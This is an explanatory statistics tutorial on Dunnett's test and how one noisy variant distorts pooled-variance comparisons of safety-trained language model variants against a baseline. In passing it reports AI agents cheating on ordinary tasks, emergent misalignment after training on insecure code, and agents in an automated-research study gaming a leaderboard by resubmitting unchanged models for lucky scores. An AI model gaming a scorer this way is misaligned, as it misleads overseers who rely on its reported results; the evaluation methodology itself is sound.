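# Dunnett's test with unequal variances: comparing safety-trained model variants with one baseline when one variant is noisy

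## How Dunnett's test compares several variants with one baseline

Dunnett's test is a statistical procedure that compares several groups with one reference group. Charles Dunnett (1955) wrote *A Multiple Comparison Procedure for Comparing Several Treatments with a Control* with agronomists and pharmacologists in mind. Agronomists test which chemicals change crop yield by comparing treated plots with a few untreated ones, and pharmacologists assay drug samples against a standard preparation. Language model developers make the same kind of comparison when they try out safety training. They train several variants of one baseline model with different recipes or settings, then score the baseline and the variants on an evaluation made up of items such as prompts, scenarios or tasks. Each model's scores form a group. Each comparison is the difference between one variant's mean score and the baseline's,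 so k variants give k comparisons.

Unlike a series of ordinary t tests, Dunnett's test limits the chance of a false positive across all k comparisons together. Its standard form also makes a single estimate of the noise in the scores from all groups combined. This reduces the amount of data needed when the groups are equally noisy, but gives misleading results when one group is much noisier than the rest.

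### Why testing each variant at 5 percent is not enough

If a variant has the same true mean score as the baseline, a test at the 5 percent level will still give a significant result in one evaluation out of twenty. With k such variants and independent tests, the chance of no false positives is 0.95^k, so the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95^k. This is 19 percent for four tests, 22.6 percent for five and about 64 percent for twenty. In *Correcting for multiple-testing in multi-arm trials*, Wason, Stecher and Mander (2014) use the four-test figure to warn clinical researchers. A developer who separately tests twenty useless modifications will more likely than not find at least one that appears to have an effect.

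The familywise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive in a set of comparisons. A procedure has strong control of this rate at 5 percent if the rate stays at or below 5 percent no matter which variants truly differ from the baseline. Strong control matters because usually at least one variant does differ. If one of four variants has a large effect and the other three have none, the chance of a false positive among those three must still be at most 5 percent.

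Language model evaluations have the same problem, though the formula can overstate its size. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models on 400 questions and tested all six pairs without correction. At least one false positive appeared in 19 percent of the simulated evaluations. Six independent tests would have given 26.5 percent, but the rate was lower because tests that share a model tend to produce false positives together. Mandujano Reyes then scored six open models of similar accuracy on 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Five of the fifteen pairs differed significantly before correction, and three did after.

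Trial statisticians disagree about which sets of comparisons need this protection. Molloy, White and colleagues (2022) argue in *Multiplicity adjustments in parallel-group multi-arm trials sharing a control group* that it depends on how separate the claims are. If a company tests several doses of one drug, and success at any dose would support the claim that the drug works, the doses form one family. Drugs with different mechanisms do not form a family, even in the same trial. STAMPEDE, a prostate cancer trial that began with five experimental arms, controlled the error rate of each comparison separately. Choodari-Oskooei, Bratton and colleagues (2020) explain in *Adding new experimental arms to randomised clinical trials* that its designers did this because each arm tested a distinct hypothesis.

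By the same reasoning, five strengths of one safety penalty are a family, because the developer would report success if any of them worked. Five unrelated recipes are probably also a family if the developer means to ship whichever scores best and call it an improvement. The case is harder if each recipe has its own write-up, and a reader could then accept unadjusted tests as long as all five results are reported.

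### What the shared baseline changes

The 22.6 percent figure for five tests assumes that the comparisons are independent, but they are not when they share a baseline. If the baseline happens to be tested on a sample of items on which it does badly, its observed mean falls below its true mean, and every variant looks better by comparison. Dunnett criticized an earlier method by Roessler for ignoring this dependence.

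Sharing a baseline makes the comparisons dependent, which lowers the familywise error rate. Howard, Brown and colleagues (2018), in *Recommendations on multiple testing adjustment in multi-arm trials*, computed this rate for unadjusted tests at the 5 percent level. With two comparisons, it is 9.75 percent if each has its own control group and 9.08 percent if they share one. With three, the rates are 14.26 and 12.54 percent. For five comparisons with a shared baseline, the probability integral in *Dunnett's and Tukey's procedures under mixed model covariance structures* by Ivanchenko and Yamnenko (2026) gives about 18 percent.

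The expected number of false positives, however, is the same in both designs, as the regulatory review *The use of complex clinical trials* points out. With five variants that don't truly differ from the baseline, it is 0.25 per evaluation. With a shared baseline, fewer evaluations contain a false positive, but those that do contain more of them on average. For two comparisons, Howard and colleagues put the chance that both are false positives at 0.25 percent with separate control groups and 0.93 percent with a shared one. Dunnett's adjustment lowers the shared-group figure only to 0.39 percent. So if all five variants beat the baseline by similar margins, the evidence is weaker than five separate experiments would give, and an unlucky baseline sample is the first explanation to suspect.

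The size of the correlation follows from the variances. Let every score have variance σ² and every group n scores. A difference between two means then has variance σ²/n + σ²/n = 2σ²/n. Two differences that share the baseline have its variance, σ²/n, in common. Dividing the common part by the whole gives a correlation of 1/2, whatever σ and n are. For groups of unequal size, with n₀ scores for the baseline and nᵢ and nⱼ for two variants, the correlation is

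ρᵢⱼ = 1 / √[(n₀/nᵢ + 1)(n₀/nⱼ + 1)].

A baseline with twice as many scores as each variant therefore has a correlation of 1/3, because its own error is smaller.

### The test step by step

1. For each variant i, subtract the baseline's mean score from the variant's mean score.
2. Compute the pooled variance s². Within each group, take every score's deviation from that group's own mean and square it. Add up the squares over all groups, baseline included, and divide by the degrees of freedom, N − (k + 1), where N is the total number of scores. With equal group sizes, s² is simply the average of the group variances.
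3. Compute the standard error of the difference, s × √(1/nᵢ + 1/n₀).
4. Divide: t = difference / (s × √(1/nᵢ + 1/n₀)).
5. Call the difference significant if t, ignoring its sign, exceeds a critical value c that depends on the number of variants, the degrees of freedom and the correlations. Equivalently, the interval difference ± c × standard error must exclude zero.

Degrees of freedom measure how much information a variance estimate rests on. Each group uses up one, because its mean comes from the same data. (The documentation of one R function, *Dunnett's Many-to-One Comparisons Test*, prints N − k. With k variants plus a baseline, the right number is one lower.)

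Dunnett illustrated the test by comparing the strength of fabric from three chemical treatments with that from a standard process, using three measurements of each. The mean was 50 pounds for the standard and 61, 52 and 45 pounds for the treatments, with variances of 19, 27, 9 and 21 in the same order. The average variance is 19, on 12 − 4 = 8 degrees of freedom, so the pooled standard deviation is 4.36 and the standard error of each difference is 4.36 × √(2/3) = 3.56. The first treatment is 11 pounds stronger than the standard, so t = 3.09. This difference is significant because it exceeds 2.94, the critical value in Dunnett's table for three comparisons at 8 degrees of freedom. The other two differences, with t = 0.56 and t = −1.40, are far from significant.

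### Where the critical value comes from

Dunnett's test computes each t statistic as an ordinary t test with a pooled variance does, but compares it with a different critical value, c. The familywise error rate is the probability that the largest of the k statistics exceeds c when no variant differs from the baseline, and c must make that probability 5 percent. Finding c requires the joint distribution of all k statistics, which is the multivariate t distribution. This is the distribution of correlated normal variables all divided by the same estimated standard deviation s.

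The calculation is less forbidding than the name. The statistics depend on one another in only two ways: through the baseline's mean and through s. Fix the baseline's error at v, in units of its own standard error, and fix the ratio of s to the true σ at w. Given both, the k comparisons are independent, and each stays within ±c with probability Φ(v + cw√2) − Φ(v − cw√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. All k stay within bounds with that probability raised to the power k. Averaging over the possible values of v and w gives the condition for c:

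0.95 = ∫∫ [Φ(v + cw√2) − Φ(v − cw√2)]^k φ(v) f(w) dv dw

Here φ is the normal density and f is the density of w, which is wide when there are few degrees of freedom and concentrates around 1 as they increase. Dunnett could not evaluate the two-sided version in 1955, so he published a conservative approximation. For five comparisons, his table gives a critical value of 2.55 at infinite degrees of freedom (the exact value is 2.511) and 3.88 at 5 degrees of freedom (the exact value is 3.615). Statistical software now solves the integral directly.

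The table below gives two-sided critical values at the 5 percent level. The Dunnett column comes from Ivanchenko and Yamnenko. The last column uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 percent by the number of comparisons, so with five comparisons it tests each at 1 percent.

| Degrees of freedom | One comparison, no correction | Five comparisons, Dunnett | Five comparisons, Bonferroni |
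|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.571 | 3.615 | 4.032 |
| 10 | 2.228 | 2.990 | 3.169 |
| 20 | 2.086 | 2.735 | 2.845 |
| 60 | 2.000 | 2.582 | 2.66 |
| infinite | 1.960 | 2.511 | 2.576 |

Bonferroni is valid however the comparisons depend on one another, but this requires a higher threshold than Dunnett's. At 5 degrees of freedom, Bonferroni's intervals are about 12 percent wider. With plenty of data, the difference shrinks to under 3 percent, since Dunnett's threshold of 2.511 is equivalent to testing each comparison at 1.2 percent instead of 1 percent. A developer with large groups therefore loses little by using Bonferroni. The exact correlation also has little effect. At infinite degrees of freedom, Dunnett's threshold for five comparisons would be 2.569 with no correlation and 2.407 with a correlation of 0.75.

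The number of comparisons matters more, because adding a variant can raise the p-values of the others. The University of Virginia Library's *Understanding Dunnett's Test* describes a question from chemistry students who added one compound to their analysis and found that the result for a different compound was no longer significant, although nothing about that compound had changed. In the library's one-sided simulation, a t of 2.1 has a p-value of 0.02 as the only comparison, 0.08 as one of five and 0.12 as one of ten. The list of variants should therefore be final before anyone looks at the scores, and the count should include variants that a developer tested but left out of the write-up.

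Language model evaluations often correct for more comparisons than the question requires. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluation results, adjusts over every pair of models, or 36 comparisons for nine models. *MoE–LoRA Methods for Multilingual Adaptation* (2026), a study of fine-tuning methods, reports seven configurations against one base model but corrects over all 28 pairs of systems, and acknowledges that a planned comparison with the base would have been less conservative. Both use Holm's method, a stepwise refinement of Bonferroni that applies the full correction to the smallest p-value and a weaker one to each later p-value. With 28 pairs, a normally distributed statistic has to reach about 3.12 to pass the first step, whereas Dunnett's value for seven comparisons with a baseline is 2.613. Correcting over all pairs is right for a leaderboard, where every ranking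 is a claim, but it reduces power, the chance of detecting a real difference, when the question is only about the baseline.

### A baseline and five variants

This example compares five variants, V1 to V5, with one baseline. Each of the six models answers a separate set of 50 items from the same pool and receives a score from 0 to 100 on each item, with higher scores for safer behaviour. V1's mean score is 7 points below the baseline's, V5's is 10 points above it, and those of V2, V3 and V4 are equal to it. The scores in each group have a standard deviation of 10.

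The pooled standard deviation is then also 10, and the standard error of every difference is 10 × √(1/50 + 1/50) = 2.0 points. With 300 scores and six groups, there are 294 degrees of freedom. Interpolating between the last two rows of the table gives a critical value of about 2.53.

| Variant | Difference from baseline | t | 95% interval, adjusted for five comparisons | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
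| V1 | −7 | −3.5 | −12.1 to −1.9 | significantly lower |
| V2, V3, V4 | 0 | 0 | −5.1 to 5.1 | no significant difference |
| V5 | +10 | 5.0 | 4.9 to 15.1 | significantly higher |

Any difference larger than 2.53 × 2.0, or about 5.1 points, counts as significant. V5 exceeds this threshold by a wide margin and V1 by about two points. The differences for V2 to V4 are not significant, but their intervals still include true differences of up to 5 points in either direction. A Bonferroni correction would raise the threshold to about 5.2 points and give the same results, but it would need roughly 5 percent more items to produce intervals as narrow as Dunnett's.

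### What pooling buys

A test of V1 against the baseline could estimate the variance from those two groups alone, using 100 scores with 98 degrees of freedom. Pooling the variance across all six groups triples the degrees of freedom to 294 without requiring more items.

At this sample size the gain is small. The typical error in the estimated standard deviation falls from about 7 percent to about 4 percent, and the critical value falls from 2.55 to 2.53. The gain is much larger when groups are small. If each group has six scores, for example because a developer retrains each recipe six times and keeps one average score per model, two groups provide 10 degrees of freedom and all six groups provide 30. The critical value then falls from 2.99 to 2.66, so a difference that is 11 percent smaller can reach significance.

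Pooling also guards against variance estimates that are badly off by chance. The University of Virginia Library article simulates a laboratory experiment with one control and ten compounds, three measurements each. Every group has a true standard deviation of 5, but the sample standard deviations ranged from 0.66 to 8.76. For the compound with 0.66, the standard error of its difference from the control would be about 1.5 if calculated from those two groups alone. The true value is 4.1, and the pooled estimate, with 22 degrees of freedom, is 4.3. If the groups really are equally noisy, their sample variances differ only by chance, and averaging them reduces that error.

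### What the test assumes

The documentation of SciPy, a widely used Python library for scientific computing, lists three assumptions for the test.

Dunnett's test assumes that observations are independent within and between groups. The example meets this assumption because each model is tested on its own items. Most real evaluations do not, because they test all models on the same items or run each item several times.

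Dunnett's test assumes that scores within each group are normally distributed. Scores between 0 and 100 can be only approximately normal, and pass-or-fail scores are far from normal. With 50 items per group this usually matters little, because the test compares means, and means of 50 scores are close to normally distributed unless the scores are extremely skewed. With only three or six scores per group, the means may not be close to normal.

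Dunnett's test assumes that the true variance is the same in every group. The integral for the critical value contains a single σ, and every standard error in the example contains the same s. Violations of this assumption are hard to detect in small samples. The variances in Dunnett's fabric data ranged from 9 to 27, but three measurements per group can easily produce that spread by chance. With 50 items per group, a large difference in noise would be obvious from the group standard deviations, but the standard test only averages their squares.

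## What counts as one observation, and why variances differ between variants

In the example with five variants, each group had 50 scores because each model answered 50 items once. If each model had answered every item ten times, each group would have 500 responses to 50 items from one trained model. The n in the standard error could then be 500, 50 or 1. The right choice depends on the claim the developer wants to test.

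### Matching the observation to the claim

The narrowest claim is about one trained model on a fixed list of items, for instance that V5 in its present form answers these 50 prompts more safely than the baseline. A developer may need no more than that, for example when a contract lists the requests the model must refuse. A repeat of the evaluation would use the same model and items, so only the responses and the judge's verdicts on them could change, and each response is therefore one observation.

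Most evaluations are meant to support conclusions about prompts they don't include. The 50 items are then a sample from a much larger population, and a repeat of the evaluation would use 50 different ones. Mandujano Reyes takes this view from Evan Miller's work on error bars for evaluations. On this view, one item is one observation. Ten responses to an item give a more precise score for that item but no information about any other, so the developer should average them into one score and keep n at 50. Items written from a template need the same care, since twenty rewordings of one scenario are closer to one item than to twenty.

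A claim about a training recipe, such as "this penalty makes models safer", is wider still. Training is partly random, so the same recipe gives a different model with another seed, and each trained model is one observation. A developer who trains each recipe once has n = 1 for this claim, however many items the evaluation contains, and one who trains each recipe six times has n = 6. Because retraining is expensive, many evaluations count only items as observations. Their results can justify shipping a particular model, but they are weak grounds for recommending its recipe to others.

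### Where the variance comes from

Mandujano Reyes writes the score of model m on question i as

s = μ + αₘ + δᵢ + γᵢₘ,

where μ is the overall mean, αₘ is the effect of the model, δᵢ is the difficulty of the question for all models alike, and γᵢₘ is everything left over. When each model answers each question once, γ mixes three things: the model's particular trouble with that question, the luck of the sampled response, and the judge's error. When a developer trains each recipe once, αₘ is also a mixture, because it contains both the effect of the recipe and the luck of the training seed. That makes five sources of variance, and the claim determines which of them count as noise.

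| Source of variance | This model on these items | This model on such items in general | The recipe on such items in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some items are harder than others for every model | no | yes | yes |
| Some items are harder for one variant in particular (item-by-variant interaction) | no | yes | yes |
| The model samples a different response each time | yes | yes | yes |
| The judge scores the same response differently | yes | yes | yes |
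| Another training seed gives another model | no | no | yes |

If all models answer the same items, the general difficulty of an item cancels out of the comparison, but the interaction between item and variant remains. For example, a variant that safety training has taught to refuse medical questions will do unusually well or badly on those items, so its difference from the baseline will depend on how many of them the evaluation happens to contain.

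All of these sources of variance except the general difficulty of items can be larger for one variant than for another. With pass-or-fail scores, the variances will be somewhat unequal whenever failure rates differ.

### Pass-or-fail scores

Score a failure as 1 and a pass as 0, and let p be the true failure rate. The mean score is p. A failure lies 1 − p above the mean and occurs with probability p, while a pass lies p below it and occurs with probability 1 − p. The variance is therefore

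p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

The variance of a pass/fail result, scored 0 or 1, peaks at 0.25 when the model fails half the time and falls towards zero as the failure rate approaches 0 or 100 percent.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched in December 2026, gives an idea of the range. One of its benchmarks measures how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The table's rates come from the tracker, except those for Claude Fable 5.2, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which come from InternetUA's Ukrainian news report on it, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

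| Model | Cheating rate p | Variance p(1 − p) | Variance relative to GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 0.008 | 1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 0.039 | 5 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 0.074 | 9 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 0.151 | 19 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 0.250 | 31 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 0.234 | 29 |

The noise ratio r compares standard deviations, so a variance ratio of 31 means r is about 5.6. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheats most often, but Grok 4.7 is slightly noisier because its rate is closer to one half.

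These models come from different developers, and variants of one baseline will often differ less. But a safety-training recipe that works changes the failure rate, which changes the variance. If the baseline fails on 40 percent of items and a good variant fails on 2 percent, their variances are 0.240 and 0.020. The baseline is then the noisy group, and every comparison includes it.

The table gives variances of single attempts. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a benchmark with 25 scenarios in 11 environments and five repeats of each version. For a claim about ordinary tasks in general, one observation would be a scenario, scored by the share of attempts in which the agent cheated. The variance of these shares can range from zero, if the agent cheats equally often in every scenario, to p(1 − p), if it always cheats in some scenarios and never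 in the others. The ratio of 31 could therefore be smaller or larger if it were calculated from scenarios instead of attempts.

If a variant has the same true failure rate as the baseline, any significant difference between them is a false positive. By the formula, these two groups have exactly the same variance when each model answers each item once, so a test that used only them would not face unequal variances. In Dunnett's test, the problem comes from a third group, such as a variant that fails half the time, because its variance enters the pooled estimate.

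### How sampling and items share the variance

For a model that answers each item once, p(1 − p) covers both the choice of items and the sampling of responses. Let pᵢ be the model's failure rate on item i. Then

p(1 − p) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of the pᵢ.

The variance of a single pass-or-fail answer is the sampling noise, averaged over items, plus the variance in failure rate between items. Two variants that both fail half the time have the same total variance, 0.25, but can divide it in opposite ways. One may have a 50% chance of failing each item, so all its variance is sampling noise. The other may always fail half the items and never fail the rest, so all its variance is between items, and repeating the same items would give identical results. If each variant answers each item once, the two are equally noisy for a claim about such items in general, but only the first is noisy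 for a claim about these particular items.

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how often a model's responses to the same harmful prompt differ between runs. Four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters were each given 876 harmful prompts 20 times, with five runs at each of four temperatures, the setting that controls how random the output is. A judge model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled the 70,080 responses as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. At temperature 1.0, the share of prompts whose five responses received more than one label ranged from 12.6 percent (Gemma 3 12B) to 23.6 percent (Llama 3.1 8B). Even at temperature 0, where a model should always pick its most likely next word, the range was 4.9 to 12.0 percent.

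Many of these changes cancel out in a mean over 876 prompts. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, refused about 79 percent of the time, so the variance of a single refuse-or-not score is 0.79 × 0.21, or about 0.165. This gives the overall refusal rate a standard error of 1.4 percentage points for a claim about such prompts in general. If the 23.6 percent of prompts whose label changed at temperature 1.0 were all coin tosses and no other prompt varied, the variance from sampling noise would be 0.236 × 0.25 = 0.059, about a third of the total. The standard error for a claim about these 876 prompts would then be 0.8 points. So for this model, differences between prompts probably contribute more variance than sampling noise does.

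Larsen also found that prompts with higher compliance rates had less stable labels, with rank correlations between −0.47 and −0.70, and took this to mean that models answer borderline requests inconsistently. Part of the correlation is arithmetic, because most prompts nearly always drew refusals, and a prompt that moves from no compliance to some compliance must become less stable. Instability was also concentrated in certain subjects. For Llama 3.1 8B, with a different judge, 89 percent of 112 copyright-related prompts were unstable, meaning fewer than 16 of the 20 responses shared a label, while none of 15 self-harm prompts were. A variant that becomes inconsistent on one subject may therefore be much noisier on an evaluation with many items on that subject than on one with few.

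Lowering the temperature would reduce the sampling noise, but Mandujano Reyes, following Miller, advises against doing it for that purpose. If the deployed model runs at temperature 1.0, a score at temperature 0 measures it at a setting nobody will use.

### Graded scores

On a graded scale, two groups with equal means can have very different variances. Suppose that a variant's scores on 47 of 50 items average 80 points with a standard deviation of 10, and that it gives catastrophic answers, scored 0, on the other three. Those three answers lower its mean only to 75.2, but they raise its variance from 100 to 0.94 × 10² + 0.94 × 0.06 × 80² = 455, which more than doubles its standard deviation, to 21.3. Safety scores naturally show this pattern, because a variant can be harmless on nearly every prompt and fail badly on a few.

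Sampling noise on graded scores also differs between models. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports it for four reasoning models, using StrongREJECT scores, which rate the harmfulness of a response from 0 to 1. The standard deviation between responses to the same prompt averaged 0.212, 0.230, 0.105 and 0.045. The largest is about five times the smallest, a gap close to the one between Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.2 Astra. When the model's written reasoning was also held fixed, the averages fell to 0.108, 0.118, 0.065 and 0.003. Much of the noise therefore arises while the model reasons, before it begins its answer.

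### The judge

A judge adds noise when it scores the same response differently on different occasions. Larsen could measure this noise because some models at temperature 0 gave identical responses, character for character, in all five runs. The judge gave the two responses different labels in 0.44 percent of identical pairs from Llama 3.1 8B and 3.61 percent of those from Qwen 2.5 7B, presumably because more of Qwen's responses lay near the border between two labels. At least 9 of Qwen's 81 label changes at temperature 0 came from the judge alone. Judge noise could likewise differ between a variant and the baseline if the variant hedges where the baseline refuses outright.

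The choice of judge also affects the measured refusal rate. Llama 3.1 70B counted 87 percent of 35,005 responses as refusals and Claude 3.5 Haiku counted 80 percent, though the two agreed on 89.1 percent of the responses. Using one judge for all models removes most of this gap from the comparison, since a strict judge lowers the baseline's score as well as the variants' scores. The gap still affects the comparison to the extent that the judge is stricter with one variant's style.

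### Training seeds

There is less evidence on training seeds, because each observation requires a training run. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow task such as writing insecure code begins to give harmful answers to unrelated prompts. They trained 12 open models on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code, with two seeds. Each resulting model completed 240 unfinished sentences three times, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the 720 completions from 0 to 10, where 10 is fully aligned. The effect is the mean score after secure code minus the mean after insecure code.

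| Model | Effect, seed 100 | Effect, seed 200 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 (p < 0.001) | 4.42 (p < 0.001) |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 (p < 0.001) | 1.21 (p < 0.001) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 (p < 0.001) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 (p < 0.05) |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 (p < 0.001) |

The other seven models showed no significant effect. The study would have found two susceptible models with seed 100 alone and five with seed 200 alone.

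Some of the gap between the columns comes from sampling rather than training, because each model also generated new completions. For Llama-3.1-70B, the effect of 0.99 is not significant, which implies a standard error above 0.5. If the other seed was about as noisy, the gap of 1.07 between the two has a standard error of at least 0.7 and could be chance. Two seeds per model are enough to show that conclusions change from seed to seed, but too few to measure the variance between seeds well for any one model.

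The p-values also show unequal noise. On seed 200, an effect of 1.00 for Qwen3-30B-Base was significant at the 0.1 percent level, which in an ordinary two-sided test requires a standard error below about 0.30. An effect of 2.29 for DeepSeek-V3.1-Base was significant at the 5 percent level but not at the 1 percent level, so its standard error must have been above 0.89. The DeepSeek comparison was almost three times as noisy as the Qwen one, although both had the same number of completions.

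A recipe that succeeds on some seeds and fails on others can be even noisier. If it fails on a fraction q of seeds, and failure lowers the score by d points, the variance between seeds is q(1 − q)d², which is the pass-or-fail formula multiplied by d². With q = 0.5 and d = 20 points, the standard deviation is 10 points, whereas a steady recipe might vary by 1 or 2 points. If the developer trained each recipe only once, adding more items, however many, would not reveal this difference.

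For claims about training recipes, using a single finished model as the baseline makes the variances unequal by design, because the baseline has no variance between seeds and every variant does. Schreiber and Goldstein trained their secure-code models with the same seeds as their insecure-code models, which avoids this problem. Their stated reason for the comparison was to isolate the effect of the insecure code, since any further training can make a model somewhat less aligned.

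### How a study of 1,601 methods reported its uncertainty

The largest recent comparison of this kind is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). They had AI agents propose 1,601 training methods against ten failures, such as deception and sycophancy, and compared the trained models with the original model. The best method for each failure beat this baseline on a benchmark the agents never saw.

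Chen and colleagues give 95 percent intervals on individual benchmarks, which average about 200 test examples each. They required at least 25 independently graded units per benchmark. For items generated from templates, they counted each underlying scenario, not each expanded row, as one unit. The scenario is the right unit for a claim about such items in general.

They also checked that methods did not damage general ability, and rejected a model if its 95 percent interval on any of three ability benchmarks lay entirely below the baseline's. This rule is more lenient than a direct test of the difference. When two groups have equal standard errors, their intervals separate only at a difference of 2 × 1.96 = 3.92 standard errors, but a direct test needs only 1.96 × √2 = 2.77. Chen and colleagues state that their rule misses drops of up to roughly 11 to 13 points; a direct test at the same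 level would have caught drops of about 8 or 9. All ten reported methods passed, even though scores for following instructions fell for every one of them, by 9.5 to 12.0 points for five.

The search also biases the reported score upwards, as Chen and colleagues note, because that score is the best of roughly 150 for each failure. If 150 methods were equally good and equally noisy, the best observed score would on average be about 2.6 standard errors above their shared true score. If some were noisier, the winner would tend to be one of the noisy ones. In 26 of the 39 confirmed cases of cheating, an agent exploited the noise by resubmitting an unchanged model to get another draw from the scorer. One of these resubmissions reached the top three of its leaderboard by luck.

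Chen and colleagues trained each of 30 ideas from human researchers with three seeds, while the agents submitted one trained model per attempt. An interval computed over test examples for one such model accounts for the choice of examples but not for variation between training seeds. Better evidence about the methods comes from another part of the study, where the selected methods also improved models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large as the ones the agents had used to develop them.

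## What pooling does to the other verdicts when one group is noisy

With equal group sizes, the pooled variance is the average of all the group variances, so it suits a comparison only if the two groups being compared have about the same variance on average. For a quieter pair, the standard error is too large and the test misses real differences, while for a noisier pair it is too small and the test shows differences that may not exist. One noisy variant causes both errors in the same evaluation because the pooled variance is then higher than the quiet groups' variance but lower than the noisy variant's.

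### The size of the distortion

Suppose that the baseline and all but one of the k variants have a true standard deviation of σ, and that the remaining variant has a standard deviation of rσ, where r is the noise ratio. Every group has n scores. Of the k + 1 groups, k are quiet, so the pooled variance is on average

σ²(k + r²) / (k + 1).

The test multiplies this by 2/n to get the variance of each difference. For a quiet variant, the true variance of the difference is 2σ²/n. The standard error of every quiet comparison is therefore too large by a factor of

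√[(k + r²) / (k + 1)].

For the noisy variant, the true variance of the difference is σ²/n + r²σ²/n. Its standard error is off by a factor of

√[2(k + r²) / ((k + 1)(1 + r²))].

With five variants and r = 3, the pooled variance is (14/6)σ², or about 2.33σ². The pooled standard error is 1.53 times the correct value in the quiet comparisons and 0.68 times the correct value in the noisy one.

The number of scores, n, cancels out of both factors, so more data do not remove the bias. A developer can recover the lost power in the quiet comparisons by using 2.33 times as many items, but the noisy comparison's false-positive rate stays too high at any sample size.

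With one variant (k = 1), one baseline and equal group sizes, the factor for the noisy comparison is exactly 1, because averaging the two variances gives the right standard error however much they differ. With more variants, the distortion comes entirely from the groups outside the comparison.

The number of variants affects the two kinds of comparison in opposite ways. The table shows this with large-sample false-positive rates for r = 3.

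| Variants | Quiet comparisons: standard error relative to correct value | Noisy comparison: standard error relative to correct value | Noisy comparison: intended false-positive rate | Noisy comparison: actual false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.91 | 0.86 | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 1.53 | 0.68 | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| 9 | 1.34 | 0.60 | 0.7% | 10.7% |
| 20 | 1.18 | 0.53 | 0.4% | 12.7% |

Adding quiet variants dilutes the noisy one's contribution to the pooled variance. This helps the quiet comparisons, but it also pulls the pooled variance further below the correct value for the noisy comparison. A developer with twenty variants, one of them noisy, therefore loses little power on the quiet ones but runs a high risk of a false positive on the noisy one.

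### The five-variant example with a noisy V5

If V5's standard deviation in the earlier example rises from 10 to 30 while all the means stay the same, the pooled variance is (5 × 100 + 900)/6 = 233 and the pooled standard deviation is 15.3. With 50 scores per group, the standard error of every difference rises from 2.0 to 3.06 points. The critical value is still about 2.53.

| Variant | Difference from baseline | t with pooled variance | t with the correct standard error | Verdict of the pooled test |
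|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | −7 | −2.29 | −3.50 | no significant difference |
| V2, V3, V4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no significant difference |
| V5 | +10 | 3.27 | 2.24 | significantly higher |

V1's harm to safety is no longer significant, although neither V1's scores nor the baseline's have changed. A quiet variant's difference from the baseline now has to reach 7.7 points to be significant, up from 5.1. V5's difference of 10 points passes this threshold, but its correct standard error is √(100/50 + 900/50) = 4.47 points, and with that standard error the difference is not significant.

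Pooling would have similar effects with other sets of scores. Suppose V1's true difference is 7 points, or 3.5 correct standard errors. In large samples, a test with the correct standard error would detect it about 84 percent of the time. The pooled test requires an observed difference of 2.511 × 1.53 = 3.84 correct standard errors, which occurs only 37 percent of the time. If V5 were truly no different from the baseline, its observed difference would need to exceed only 2.511 × 0.68 = 1.72 correct standard errors to count as significant, so its false-positive rate would rise from 1.2 percent to about 8.6 percent.

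The quiet variants each have a false positive rate of only about 0.01 percent. The familywise error rate is therefore also close to 8.6 percent, and nearly all of it comes from V5. That overall rate is not alarming, but it doesn't show that the test is far too lenient on V5 and far too strict on the other four variants.

The next table shows results for five variants at different noise ratios. The power column gives the power to detect a difference that a correct test would find 84 percent of the time.

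| Noise ratio r | Quiet comparisons: standard error relative to correct value | Quiet comparisons: power | Noisy comparison: standard error relative to correct value | Noisy comparison: false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 84% | 1.00 | 1.2% |
| 1.5 | 1.10 | 77% | 0.86 | 3.0% |
| 2 | 1.22 | 66% | 0.77 | 5.2% |
| 3 | 1.53 | 37% | 0.68 | 8.6% |
| 5 | 2.24 | 2% | 0.62 | 11.9% |

At r = 1.5, the pooled test loses a modest amount of power, though the noisy comparison's error rate has more than doubled. At r = 5, which is a little less than the ratio between Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.2 Astra on single attempts, the pooled test has almost no chance of detecting V1's difference.

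The same problem occurs in drug dose studies. *The Dunnett procedure with possibly heterogeneous variances* (2023) points out that extra variance in one treatment group, such as the highest dose, also lowers the power of the comparisons for the other groups. The highest dose often has such a large effect that its own result is clear despite the noise, so the extra variance mainly harms the comparisons for lower doses.

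### Pass-or-fail scores

A model whose safety recipe fails badly can be the noisy group, as the highest dose can be in a dosing study. Suppose each model answers 400 items once. The baseline and V2 to V4 each fail on 24 items (6 percent), V1 fails on 4 (1 percent) and V5 fails on 200 (50 percent).

The variances, calculated as p(1 − p), are 0.0564 for the baseline and each of V2 to V4, 0.0099 for V1 and 0.25 for V5. The pooled variance is the average over the six groups, 0.0809, which gives every difference a standard error of 2.01 percentage points. V1's improvement of 5 points then has a t of 2.49, just below the critical value of 2.511. If only the variances of V1 and the baseline are used, the standard error is 1.29 points and t is 3.88.

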